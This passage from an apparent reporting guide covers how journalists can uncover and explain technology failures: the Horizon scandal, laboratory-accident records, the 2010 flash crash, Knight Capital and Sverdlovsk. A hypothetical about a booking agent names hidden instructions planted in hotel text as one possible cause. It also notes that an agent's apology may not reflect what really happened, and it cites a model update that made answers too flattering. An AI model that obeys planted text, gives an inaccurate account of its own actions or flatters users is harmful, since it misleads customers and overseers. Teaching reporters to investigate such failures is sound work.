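The AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of these cases, which supports the suspicion that news-based catalogues miss technical failures in which nobody dies. But many X users are programmers, so the search found many failures of coding tools and probably missed most failures in clinics, schools and benefit offices. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. More people were also using AI agents by the end, and without usage figures nobody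 can tell whether the agents became worse.

### Horizon: the second letter

Britain's Post Office scandal is the best-documented case of a computer failure that reporters could have found years earlier, though it involved ordinary accounting software with no AI. In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by sub-postmasters. Their contracts made them liable for losses caused by carelessness or error. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, took many sub-postmasters to court. More than 700 were convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to *Attention to Post Office Horizon IT scandal* (Tobitt, 2024).

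The pattern was in the court records almost from the start, but each case on its own looked like a story about a dishonest shopkeeper. Loose Wire Blog's *Why did journalists ignore the biggest miscarriage of justice* lists 6 prosecutions based on Horizon in 2000, followed by 41, 64, 56 and 59 in the next four years, for a total of 226 by the end of 2004.

The *Daily Mail* covered one of these cases, the 2008 conviction of Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire. But according to The New World's *How Fleet Street missed the Post Office scandal*, the paper was interested in the 60 or so people who came to court to cheer her. The case had stopped at attribution, one of the six filters. Even Hamilton did not suspect the equipment until other sub-postmasters contacted her after the trial.

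In 2004 Alan Bates, who had lost his Post Office branch in north Wales, wrote to Tony Collins at the computing trade magazine *Computer Weekly*. Collins was interested but could not run a story on one man's word, so he asked Bates to keep in touch. Four years later Collins received nearly the same letter from Lee Castleton, a bankrupt sub-postmaster from Yorkshire, and remembered the first one. The magazine's later editor tells the story in Archives of IT's *Bryan Glick* (2025).

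Waiting for a second source protected the magazine from a false alarm but delayed the story by four years. The delay might have been shorter if somebody had looked for a second source, since the Post Office was prosecuting about one sub-postmaster a week when Bates wrote.

Collins gave the work to Rebecca Thomson, a young reporter from local newspapers who was good at searching archives and talking to non-technical people. Together they had most of the skills that a tip of this kind requires, because he knew how government computer projects fail and she could find the victims and persuade them to talk. Seven agreed to go on the record, and the magazine published Thomson's *Bankruptcy, prosecution and disrupted livelihoods* in May 2009.

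The article states that none of the seven had firm evidence against the software, but their stories were oddly similar. Hamilton's accounts showed her £2,000 short, then £4,000 short after she followed the helpline's instructions. Alan Brown, a sub-postmaster in Falkirk, had one screen showing a £4 gain and another beside it showing a £13,000 loss for the same stock. In Yeovil, Julie Ford's accounts balanced again after the Post Office replaced parts of her equipment.

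The Post Office replied that Horizon was "extremely robust" and handled millions of transactions a day. A fraud investigator who wrote a report for one of the court cases had wrongly reasoned that a flawed system would cause trouble in all 14,000 branches. A fault that appears only in unusual conditions might affect one branch in a hundred, or 140 in all, each run by somebody who knew only about her own. When the Post Office gave *Computer Weekly* a similar argument, Glick and his colleagues concluded that it might not understand its own system. In this case, specialist knowledge helped them mainly to see that a denial was weak.

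The Post Office also told people who rang for help that nobody else had the problem. Some victims learned from the magazine that others did. Tobitt describes a sub-postmaster whose customer put a copy on the counter and told him he was not the only one. Publication therefore made the remaining cases easier to find and trace to their cause, and more victims contacted the magazine.

National newspapers barely reacted, and Thomson later spoke of a "clanging silence". The outlets that followed up often did so by luck. BBC journalists in Wales recognised a local councillor's name in the article. The freelance broadcaster Nick Wallis heard about the convictions from a taxi driver whose wife had been convicted, and his local BBC report went out in 2011. He then rang the magazine *Private Eye*. Its reporter Richard Brooks admits in GIJN's *How ‘Underestimated’ Journalists Exposed the Massive UK Post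 Office Scandal* that he was disappointed not to have noticed earlier, because the magazine had already covered Horizon as a waste of public money. The editor of the *Daily Mail* took up the cause in late 2018, after repeated complaints from the postmaster in the village where he had a weekend cottage.

*The Times* published four items about the Horizon scandal, totalling 470 words, before the sub-postmasters won their first big court victory in December 2019. *What went wrong with Horizon* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) quotes the trial's finding that Horizon had been "not remotely robust". Even after the victory, the story did not lead the national news until a television drama aired in January 2024. Within ten days of the broadcast, the prime minister promised a law to clear the victims.

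Glick attributes the delay partly to beats. Editors thought a story about accounting software was boring, and political reporters ignored it because it didn't involve politics. The Post Office also warned editors off the story. Some evidence also stayed hidden. Computer Weekly has reported that a sub-postmaster in Lancashire received £180,000 to keep quiet after an IT expert found problems with Horizon at the branch.

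*The New World* lists other failures that British trade magazines found first. *Inside Housing* wrote about dangerous cladding years before the fire at Grenfell Tower, and *Schools Week* wrote about crumbling school buildings almost a year before the government closed some of them. The list includes only successes, so it can't show how often a trade magazine warns of a failure that never happens. But reading a warning takes little time, and the national papers could have read Thomson's article the week it came out.

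### Young and the laboratory files

Thomson had to find her witnesses one by one, but Alison Young, a reporter at *USA TODAY*, looked for failures that institutions had already recorded. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs report accidents to federal regulators. In 2014, well before the argument over COVID-19's origin, Young reported what was in the regulators' files.

Young (2014) found five incidents in which investigators had confirmed that laboratory workers caught an infection or fell ill. All of the workers recovered. In two other incidents, germs reached animals. One involved hog cholera, a virus that the United States had eradicated in 1978. In the other, a cow in a healthy herd caught brucellosis from a research facility next door, and regulators suspended the research and ordered a $425,000 fine.

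Her newspaper widened the search in 2015. The resulting article, quoted in barfblog's *Inside America’s secretive biolabs*, drew on many freedom-of-information requests. It described missing vials of bacteria, escaped mice carrying deadly viruses, and a university that had repeatedly let people buy meat from experimental cattle. Local stations owned by the same group could add nearby laboratories, as Virginia's 13News Now did in its *Inside America's secretive biolabs*.

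Several institutions resisted, and how Young got around them is the most useful part of the story for other reporters. The University of Hawaii refused to release records, citing a 2002 bioterrorism law. According to Hawai'i Free Press' *Inside Univ of Hawaii's secretive biolab* (2015), which reprinted part of the investigation, the law's secrecy rules bind only certain federal agencies, not the university. *USA TODAY* had obtained other records anyway, showing that the university's laboratories were in a federal performance improvement programme.

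The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps to police such laboratories, repeatedly declined to discuss its own record. CIDRAP's *Bioterror Scan for May 11, 2016* (2016) reported that, after a request from the newspaper, the CDC admitted that regulators had cited its laboratories for serious violations six times since 2003. The CDC took almost two years to answer another request and blacked out much of what it released. But its staff had been inconsistent in blacking out text that was repeated through a chain of emails. By comparing the copies, Young (2017), in *CDC Keeps Secret Its Mishaps*, could tell that some incidents were more serious than the CDC had disclosed. In one, the air hose came off a scientist's protective suit in a laboratory for the deadliest viruses, and the email said this had happened "again".

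A weakness of records requests is that they tend to produce large totals. The 2015 investigation counted hundreds of mistakes, safety violations and near misses together. Most would count as hazards in the terms used here, and the 2014 report included five confirmed infections. A newspaper that prints only the large number risks raising a false alarm.

### What reporting laws offer

Young's method worked because laboratories had to report accidents to a regulator and she could ask public bodies for the paperwork. AI companies have far fewer duties of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws that require reports of AI incidents specifically. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the payments news site The Paypers, gives the American reporting deadlines.

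| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide the system and organisations that use it | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Companies that provide the model | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | 15 days |
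| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million a year | Much the same events as in California | 72 hours |

None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the individual reports. Under the EU's rules, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, and nobody has to combine them. California exempts the reports from its public records law, so a request like Young's would fail there. From 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary without names.

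The definitions also leave out most of what a reporter is likely to hear about. A chatbot that gives a hospital the wrong dose for one child falls far below California's threshold. In Europe it might count as a serious incident involving a high-risk system, although Mengesha and colleagues criticize the EU's definition for excluding many harms that people would ordinarily call serious. The EU's rules for high-risk systems may also take effect later than planned, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

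These laws mainly give a reporter a good question to ask. If she already knows about a failure, she can ask the company and the regulator whether and when the company reported it. If the company says it did not, it has either missed a legal deadline or decided that the event was not serious, and she can ask it to defend that decision. Neither the company nor the regulator has to answer, but a written refusal is useful if the facts come out later.

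The public can read two kinds of filing. Since 2021, American regulators have required certain companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Mengesha and colleagues treat such filings as the strongest type of evidence. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must also disclose risks that a reasonable investor would care about, and they can be liable for misleading statements.

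Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and in half of the cases they did not disclose that type of risk either before or afterwards. Filings covered the type of risk most often when systems broke down or came under attack, in 67% of cases, but did so in only 2% of cases of harm to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. For example, they did not cover a 2024 change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. Investors had little reason to care about that change, so a reporter who reads only securities filings will not find it.

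### A search routine

Suppose nobody has contacted a newspaper about the county whose new software wrongly stops payments to disabled residents. A reporter who wants to check on the software can begin with the task that takes longest.

She should file a records request with the county for the contract, the log of complaints, the supplier's error reports, and the number of payments stopped in each month before and after the county installed the software. The monthly numbers are the most valuable, because a jump in the month of installation is hard to explain away. If the county cites a secrecy law, she should read the law, as Young's newspaper did in Hawaii. She should also send the request to any other public body that holds copies, since two offices rarely black out the same lines.

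While she waits, she can spend an afternoon reading the trade press. Magazines for council managers, social workers and computing staff may have covered the same product in another county. She can also add a question about the product to calls she is making for other stories. Karl Flinders, who took over the Horizon story at *Computer Weekly*, told GIJN that he used to ask IT experts about Horizon when he was interviewing them for something else.

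Next, she should search court and tribunal filings for the supplier's name, and also for a run of similar cases against the county, because the people bringing them may not know that software was involved. Filings contain documents that no press office would hand over, but they also contain one side's argument, and judges can be wrong about computers. The judge in Castleton's case ruled that Horizon had been "working properly in all material respects", and the Post Office later cited such rulings as proof that it had.

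On users' forums, she can copy the search that Shaffer Shane and colleagues used, which looked for posts with the system's name, a word expressing surprise, and an attached image. Groups for disabled people and their carers are a better place to look than X. She should then contact each person, ask for the whole letter or conversation, and find out what else changed that month, which the researchers mostly did not do. She should also ask whether the helpline told them they were the only one with the problem.

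The low-paid workers who label a system's training data, check its answers or take angry calls often notice a fault before any manager does. They may see the same mistake forty times in a week. Many have signed nondisclosure agreements and could easily lose their jobs, so a reporter should protect their identities from the first message and avoid asking for documents that only one person could have copied. Each worker sees only a small part of the work, so the reporter needs to talk to several, preferably from different shifts or contractors.

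Developers' own reports are quick to read and sometimes frank. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model "overly flattering or agreeable". The company then said publicly that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites this example and lists what an investigator needs to find a cause: the system's activity logs, its documentation, and details of the tools it could use. Companies seldom publish the logs, so a reporter should ask for them by name and ask the company to preserve them.

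Most of these searches will turn up one unhappy person and no proof. The reporter should record that complaint in a shared file, under the name of the software, so that a colleague who receives the next one can find it. *Computer Weekly* had no story until Collins connected, from memory, two letters that had arrived four years apart. If he had left in 2007, his colleagues might have mistaken Castleton's letter for the first complaint.

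## Explaining a sudden failure in the first hours: the trading crashes

The faults in Horizon took years to reach the national news, but the market crash of May 6, 2010 was visible on trading screens across the United States as it happened. The difficulty for American newsrooms was explaining it. Within about two hours, a business channel was broadcasting the wrong cause. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation, and researchers still dispute parts of it.

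### What reporters could know that afternoon

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which averages the share prices of 30 large American companies, had been slipping all day. Morris (2015) reports in *The great flash crash of 2010* that it was down 161 points at 2 p.m. and 3.9% at 2:42. Five minutes later it was down more than 9%, or almost 1,000 points. By 3 p.m. it had regained over half of that loss, and it closed 348 points down.

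The first reports blamed Greece, whose government was cutting its budget to qualify for emergency loans. Mother Jones pointed out the same day that no news from Greece had broken at 2:30 and been reversed a few minutes later. A reporter could make that objection from the timing alone, without contacts on Wall Street. Worry about European debt had made traders nervous since the morning, but it could not explain why prices suddenly crashed and recovered within minutes.

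As prices fell, Jim Cramer, a former hedge fund manager who presents programmes on the business channel CNBC, noticed that shares in Procter & Gamble, the household goods company, were at $47. He had last seen them at $61. "That is not a real price," he said, according to VentureBeat's transcript, and he told viewers to buy. Seconds later the price had risen by $7. Ryan Chittum, writing in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), thought that Cramer was the first to point out the discrepancy.

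Cramer knew that a company that sells soap and nappies doesn't lose nearly a quarter of its value in minutes without any news. But the trades at those prices were real. CNNMoney (2010) reported that Nasdaq would cancel trades only in 296 stocks that had fallen by at least 60%, so anyone who sold Procter & Gamble near the bottom bore the loss.

Shortly after the market closed, CNBC's Matt Nesto reported that "multiple sources" had named Citigroup as the bank where somebody entered a "b" for billion instead of an "m" for million, as quoted by Hall in *Today’s Wall Street Crash May Have Been Triggered By A Typo*. The trade was supposedly in Procter & Gamble. Citigroup replied that it had no evidence of a bad trade but was investigating, and the next day it called the rumours "unfounded". InvestmentNews' *Trading error may have been real source of sell-off* (2010) mentioned Cramer's remark alongside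 CNBC's report, which made his doubt about a price look like support for the typo story.

The best early account attracted less attention. *Market Selloff* (Calculated Risk, 2010) quoted Graham Bowley of *The New York Times*, who had learned by about 6 p.m. that officials had found a "huge, anomalous, unexplained surge in selling" at about 2:45, apparently in Chicago, where the main futures market is. Bowley did not name a culprit, but the time and place he reported turned out to be right.

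| When | Known | Inferred | Rumoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30 to 3 p.m. | The Dow fell almost 1,000 points and regained over half | Greece had caused a panic; Procter & Gamble's price made no sense | |
| Soon after the 4 p.m. close | The New York Stock Exchange acknowledged "erroneous trades"; Citigroup had found none of its own | Bad orders had caused part of the fall | A Citigroup trader typed "billion" for "million" |
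| About 6 p.m. | Somebody had sold heavily at about 2:45 | The selling began in Chicago and set off other automatic selling | A trader sold $16 billion of futures instead of $16 million |
| May 11 | Regulators had found no typing error and nothing unusual in Procter & Gamble | Several events had combined | The typing error, which regulators could not yet rule out |

The last row comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators unable to explain Dow's 700-point fall*, which reported testimony to Congress by Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Her staff and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, were still working through that day's 66 million trades.

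### One rumour with many sources

The accounts of the typing error named the same bank but differed on what its trader had done. CNBC's sources described an order for Procter & Gamble shares. ABC News, as quoted by IndustryWeek, cited sources who described a $16 million trade linked to share index futures. In the versions Institutional Investor collected from traders, the order was for $15 billion or $16 billion. Glickel and Ventura (2010) gave the largest figure, writing in *Did a Fat Finger Drag Down Wall Street?* for the local news site DNAinfo that officials were looking at the sale of 16 billion futures contracts.

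Anyone who had seen the order would have known whether it was for Procter & Gamble shares or index futures, so the disagreement suggested that the sources were repeating a story they had heard. Simple arithmetic also gave reason to doubt the story. One of these futures contracts was worth about $50,000, so 16 billion of them would have been worth $800 trillion, more than ten times the value of all the world's shares. A billion Procter & Gamble shares would have been about a third of the company.

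The story lost its caveats as it spread. CNBC used the word "reportedly" and included Citigroup's reply. The British site ICFP wrote that "CNBC has reported, according to Reuters", which names two outlets but refers to a single report. iTnews' *Computer input error leads to massive Dow losses* stated the error as fact in its headline, and later had to add that regulators discounted it. The next day Mackenzie and Sender (2010), in *Plunge in US equities remains a mystery*, described the mistyped order as the "conventional wisdom" and quoted an analyst who thought it the most likely trigger.

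CNBC had more than one source, which newsrooms normally treat as a safeguard, but a second source adds evidence only if that person learned of the event in some other way. For example, if one in ten such rumours is true, and a trader is four times as likely to pass on a true one as a false one, one trader's word raises the chance that the rumour is true from 10% to 31%. A second trader with separate knowledge raises it to 64%, and five such traders raise it to 99%. If the other four all heard the rumour from the first, the chance stays at 31%.

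Nobody has shown exactly how the story reached CNBC, but *Institutional Investor* traced part of its route. One trader, Scott Redler, heard it from two separate hedge fund traders, neither of whom seems to have claimed to have seen the order. A reporter who relied only on those two traders would still have met the usual standard of two sources.

CNBC was a specialist newsroom whose reporters knew whom to call, but the people they called spent the day talking to one another. Mark Gimein wrote that the press had ended up amplifying the market's own echo chamber, in a passage reprinted in Talking Biz News' *Biz media tries to explain market drop* (2010). The division of beats may have made this worse. Television crews and share reporters were in New York, watching famous companies, while the selling had started in a Chicago market that fewer journalists followed.

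Fifteen years later, the same two news organisations made a similar mistake. On April 7, 2025, Reuters published a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs, and share prices jumped. Reuters withdrew the report a few hours later and said it had drawn on a CNBC headline, according to Mediaite's *CNBC And Reuters Fuel Market Chaos With Inaccurate Reporting*.

### What happened in the futures market

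The SEC and CFTC staff published their joint report in early October 2010. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole share market or to protect themselves against a fall in it. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the staff's account at length.

At 2:32 p.m., in a nervous market with fewer buyers than usual, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a further fall. It used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such an order would typically take several hours, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010), but this one took about 20 minutes.

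High-frequency traders, firms whose computers may hold an investment for less than a second, were among the first buyers. They don't like to hold much, so they soon began to sell, largely to one another. This "hot potato" trading raised the volume, and the fund's program tried to sell more as volume rose. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If the fast traders doubled the volume by passing the same contracts around, the program would try to sell 3,600, although no new buyer had appeared.

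Meanwhile, real buyers disappeared. According to the joint report, the fast traders exchanged 27,000 contracts within seconds, and the remaining offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

Other traders spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York by buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

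Individual shares then had their own crisis. Many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically because prices were moving so far, and some market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, withdrew. Orders to sell at any price met one-cent bids, which market makers had posted only because a rule required them to always quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, briefly sold for one cent.

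Such prices made memorable television, but they were unusual. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price. Procter & Gamble was in the other 14%, so journalists who began with its share price were trying to explain the market from an exception. The most extreme of these prices came after the futures had already started to recover.

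### The argument about who was to blame

*The Economist* headlined its article about the report "One big, bad trade". A reader who saw only that headline would still have blamed a single careless trader, though a different one. The day that article ran, a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010), who had read the same report, wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". The report supports both accounts, since the staff named the fund's sale as the trigger and the thin, nervous market as the reason it did so much damage.

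CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago futures exchange, objected to the emphasis on the sale. It pointed out that the fund's contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and under 5% of the selling in the steepest three and a half minutes, and that the fund sold more than half of them while the price was rising. The report's own figures support the last point, since the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 during the recovery.

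A fund's percentage of trading volume can understate its share of the new selling, because volume counts the same contract every time it changes hands. If a fund sells 500 contracts and fast traders pass them around until 10,000 have traded, the fund accounts for 5% of the volume but all of the new selling. Kirilenko and colleagues, some of whom had worked for the CFTC, found that the fast traders and other short-term dealers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. They also found that the fast traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three days before, which is evidence against the idea that their programs malfunctioned.

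The other half of CME's argument is stronger. Prices rose after 2:45 even though the same program was still selling in the same way, so the sale was dangerous only while buyers were scarce. CME's commercial reason to defend its market doesn't make its numbers wrong.

In April 2015 a new suspect emerged when the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. By making it seem that many people wanted to sell E-minis, he could push the price down and then buy. CFTC (2015) alleged only that his conduct "contributed to" the conditions that led to the crash. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and, according to CFTC (2016), admitted the agency's allegations.

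Sarao's plea establishes that he broke the law, but it is weaker evidence about the crash, because a defendant who wants a settlement has little reason to dispute market theory. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) dates his manipulation from 2009 and describes periods of it from April 2010 into 2015. If such spoofing were enough to crash the market, it should have done so many times. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined the full record of orders, including those that never led to a trade. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, and found the data consistent with the regulators' original explanation. His spoofing may have slightly reduced liquidity that was already low.

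### Why a typing error was a reasonable guess

Traders do make typing errors, which they call "fat finger" errors. This explanation let reporters blame one person for an event that otherwise involved thousands of computers, and readers could understand it from their own typing mistakes. It was also reassuring, because it implied that the market itself was sound and that the exchanges could simply cancel the trades.

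Some people doubted the fat-finger explanation at once. In *The Dow average didn't tank because of one fat finger*, a guest blogger for The Christian Science Monitor noted that he had to click through three screens to sell 500 Microsoft shares, and that "M" and "B" are not next to each other on the keyboard. A better objection was that the futures exchange already had defences against such errors. CFTC testimony described a limit on the size of any single order and a filter that rejected orders priced more than about 1% away from the last trade.

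Twelve years later, though, these defences failed at Citigroup. On the morning of May 2, 2022, Sweden's main share index fell 7.9% within minutes, and other European markets followed. Mellor (2022), in *One Citi trader’s bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash*, put the temporary loss at €300 billion. Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, said its systems were working and a market participant had sold heavily. Late that day, Citigroup admitted one of its traders had made an error "when inputting a transaction".

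The same theory about the same bank was false in 2010 and true in 2022, but the evidence was stronger the second time. In 2010 traders accused the bank, which denied it, and no record supported them. In 2022 the exchange traced the fall to a seller, and the bank then made an admission that was bound to cost it money. Such an admission is much better evidence than a denial, because a company has a motive to deny fault whether or not it is responsible.

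Even then, the first description of the slip was wrong. Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *Citigroup’s Fat-Finger Trade Seen Costing Bank More Than $50 Million* reported that the trader had added an extra zero. When British regulators fined the bank in 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that he had meant to sell $58 million of shares but had entered an order for $444 billion, far more than the $580 million an extra zero would have produced. The regulators found that he had typed the value of the sale into the box for the number of units.

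Citigroup's controls blocked part of the $444 billion order that the trader typed, and he cancelled the rest after about $1.4 billion of shares had been sold. A headline about a "$444 billion sale" would therefore exaggerate the amount sold about three-hundredfold.

### Knight Capital

Reporters can state the cause of some sudden failures almost at once. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, an American firm that handled share orders for other brokers, flooded the New York Stock Exchange with orders for about the first 45 minutes of trading. Knight said the same day that it had a technology problem. The next day it blamed newly installed trading software and announced a loss of about $440 million.

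The cause came out quickly because it lay inside one company, Knight. The exchange could see who was sending the orders, and Knight knew it had not meant to send them. Knight also could not keep quiet for long, because its shares were publicly traded and it needed new money quickly to survive. None of this was true in 2010. The mutual fund's program followed its instructions, so the fund had no malfunction to report. CME and the regulators knew which accounts had traded, but the law restricted what they could disclose about a customer.

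Reporters could therefore say within a day where Knight's failure had occurred, but the cause wasn't made public for another 14 months. In October 2013 the SEC published an order explaining that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server then kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Reports on the second day that blamed "faulty software" were accurate, but they left out the copying mistake and the emails, which other firms could learn from.

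### What to write before anyone knows the cause

On the evening of May 6, a newsroom could have led with what had happened and would not have had to correct it later. The Dow had fallen almost 1,000 points in minutes and recovered most of the loss. Officials were examining a burst of selling at about 2:45 p.m., apparently in Chicago, but nobody had established who sold or why. The statement that day from the SEC and CFTC (2010) named no cause either.

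Once a competitor has named a bank, silence is less useful because readers have already heard the name. The newsroom can report that CNBC has broadcast the claim, that the bank says it has found no such trade, and that the newsroom's own reporters have not confirmed it. This is better than hedging every sentence. In CJR's *NYT Busts Out the Weasel Words for Stock Crash* (2010), Chittum took a paragraph from *The New York Times* and deleted words like "seemed" from statements the paper knew to be true. He was right that hedging known facts only tires the reader. The sentence about the cause did need a hedge, and it said that part of the fall "appeared to be linked to trader error", but many readers would forget that wording and remember only the error.

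Before counting sources, a reporter should ask each one how they know. A source who answers "everyone on the desk is saying it" rather than "I saw the order" is passing on hearsay, so the reporter should also ask who told them. Two sources who name the same person count as one.

The article should also give the main rival explanations and the evidence that would distinguish them. If Greek news had caused the fall, there should have been Greek news at 2:30, and prices would have had no reason to rebound so soon. A mistyped futures order should have appeared in the exchange's records as a single enormous order, but the fund's program sold in many small pieces. The fall in Procter & Gamble's shares was too small to explain the Dow's. The Dow is calculated from share prices, so the company's fall from just over $60 to $39.37 took about 160 points off it, leaving more than 800 unexplained.

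It also helps to ask how often the suspected cause occurs without the failure. On May 11 *The Wall Street Journal* suggested that a hedge fund's $7.5 million options trade, placed about 20 minutes before the collapse, might have played a key role. CJR's *WSJ Stretches with Black-Swan Theory of the Crash* (2010) quotes the financial blogger Felix Salmon's reply that lots of trades of that size take place every day. The same objection applies to blaming Sarao and, to some extent, the mutual fund, which regulators found had made similar-sized hedges before. The speed of the sale and the lack of buyers were the unusual features of May 6, so the explanation has to focus on them.

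A newsroom that waits for records will sometimes be hours behind a rival whose guess was right, as "fat finger" would have been in 2022. It can partly make up for this by promptly publishing what it does know and returning to the story when the official report appears.

### When only the company has the logs

An AI agent can fail as suddenly as a market, but there may be no exchange or regulator with a copy of the records. In a hypothetical case, a travel company uses an agent to manage hotel bookings, and 31,000 customers receive cancellation emails between 10:40 and 10:58 one morning. By noon, two employees have told a reporter that a colleague typed the wrong instruction. The company says only that it is looking into "an issue". Only the company has the logs, which record what the agent read, what instructions it received and what it did.

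The reporter knows that the cancellations happened, because customers have the emails and hotels can confirm that the rooms are free. She doesn't yet know whether the agent caused them. The two employees may have read the same message in the office chat. If so, she has only one source, and the message may be a false rumor like the fat-finger story. At least five explanations are plausible, and she can begin to test most of them without the company's help.

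| Possible cause | What she can check from outside | What the logs would show |
|---|---|---|
| An employee gave a wrong instruction | Whether the cancelled bookings have something in common, such as one country or one month | The instruction, its author and the time |
| The agent misunderstood a correct instruction | Very little | A sensible instruction followed by the wrong action |
| An outsider hid instructions in text that the agent read, such as a hotel's description | Whether any hotel's page contains strange text, and when it appeared | The hidden text among the material the agent read |
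| The AI model's developer had changed the model | Whether other companies that use the model had trouble that morning | A new version in use shortly before 10:40 |
| The booking database failed, and the agent had no part in it | Whether bookings that the agent never handled also vanished | No cancellation command from the agent |

The hotels are the closest equivalent to an exchange. Each received its own cancellation messages, with times that the travel company cannot alter, and a few large chains could show her the order in which the bookings disappeared. The agent's own account is unreliable. If a customer asks it what went wrong and it apologises for having panicked, it generated that apology afterwards, and the apology may have no connection with what happened at 10:40.

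She should ask the company to preserve the logs and let an outside engineer read them, and she should print its answer. The company may prefer to blame one careless employee or the model's developer, and the developer will probably prefer to blame the company's instructions, so she should give more weight to an admission of fault from either than to an accusation against the other.

In her first story, she can report that 31,000 people lost their bookings in 18 minutes and that two employees blame a mistaken instruction, though neither claims to have seen it. She can add that the company has not released the records that would show whether they are right. She can also ask why the system could cancel 31,000 bookings before anyone had to approve it. The company can answer that on the first day, and the question will still matter whatever the cause turns out to be.

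## Weighing expert sources: laboratory leaks

The traders who repeated the story of the mistyped order had apparently never seen the order, and a reporter could have learned this by asking them. Scientists are harder to check because they usually know more than the reporter. Two arguments about whether a disease escaped from a laboratory show how relying on scientists can go wrong. The argument about anthrax in the Soviet Union took 15 years to settle, and the one about COVID-19 continues.

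### The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax is a bacterial disease of livestock that people catch by handling or eating infected animals, or by breathing in spores, the bacterium's tough dormant form. The city had a military microbiology facility, Compound 19. If the victims had inhaled spores from there, the Soviet government might have been violating the treaty banning biological weapons that it had signed in 1972.

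According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), the first press reports came from a Russian émigré publication in Frankfurt. By early 1980 the émigrés were describing an explosion at a military site, a cloud of bacteria and about a thousand deaths. The West German tabloid *Bild Zeitung* added that the site was a factory for bacteriological bombs. When the American embassy asked for an explanation, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from sick animals, which private sellers had marketed illegally.

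The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) suspected a leak and asked Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, to look at its evidence. He was not convinced. According to textbooks, anthrax developed within about a week, but new patients had kept arriving for six weeks. That seemed to fit bad meat, which can sit in a refrigerator, better than a cloud of spores, which passes in hours. He also noticed that four villages with sick animals lay in a straight line, but he thought a road might explain it, as he recalled decades later in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*.

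Meselson had another reason to be careful about what American agencies said about Sverdlovsk, because the same agencies had been wrong about "yellow rain". In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union's allies of spraying this supposed poison in Southeast Asia, and Meselson helped to refute the charge. The samples were bee droppings full of pollen, as Wade (1994) recounts in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*.

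Soviet doctors who had treated the outbreak met Meselson in Moscow in 1986, and two years later some of them toured the United States. They showed more than 200 scientists and officials photographs of victims' damaged intestines, which fitted the meat account. Meselson (1988) called the account "plausible and consistent with what is known" from earlier outbreaks in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning biologist, had gone further after his own trip to Moscow in 1986, writing that the Soviet account was "very likely to be true", according to NWA Online's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*.

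Meselson told Statecraft that he had only passed on what the Soviet doctors said and had "no great belief" either way. But in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation, according to Wampler and Blanton.

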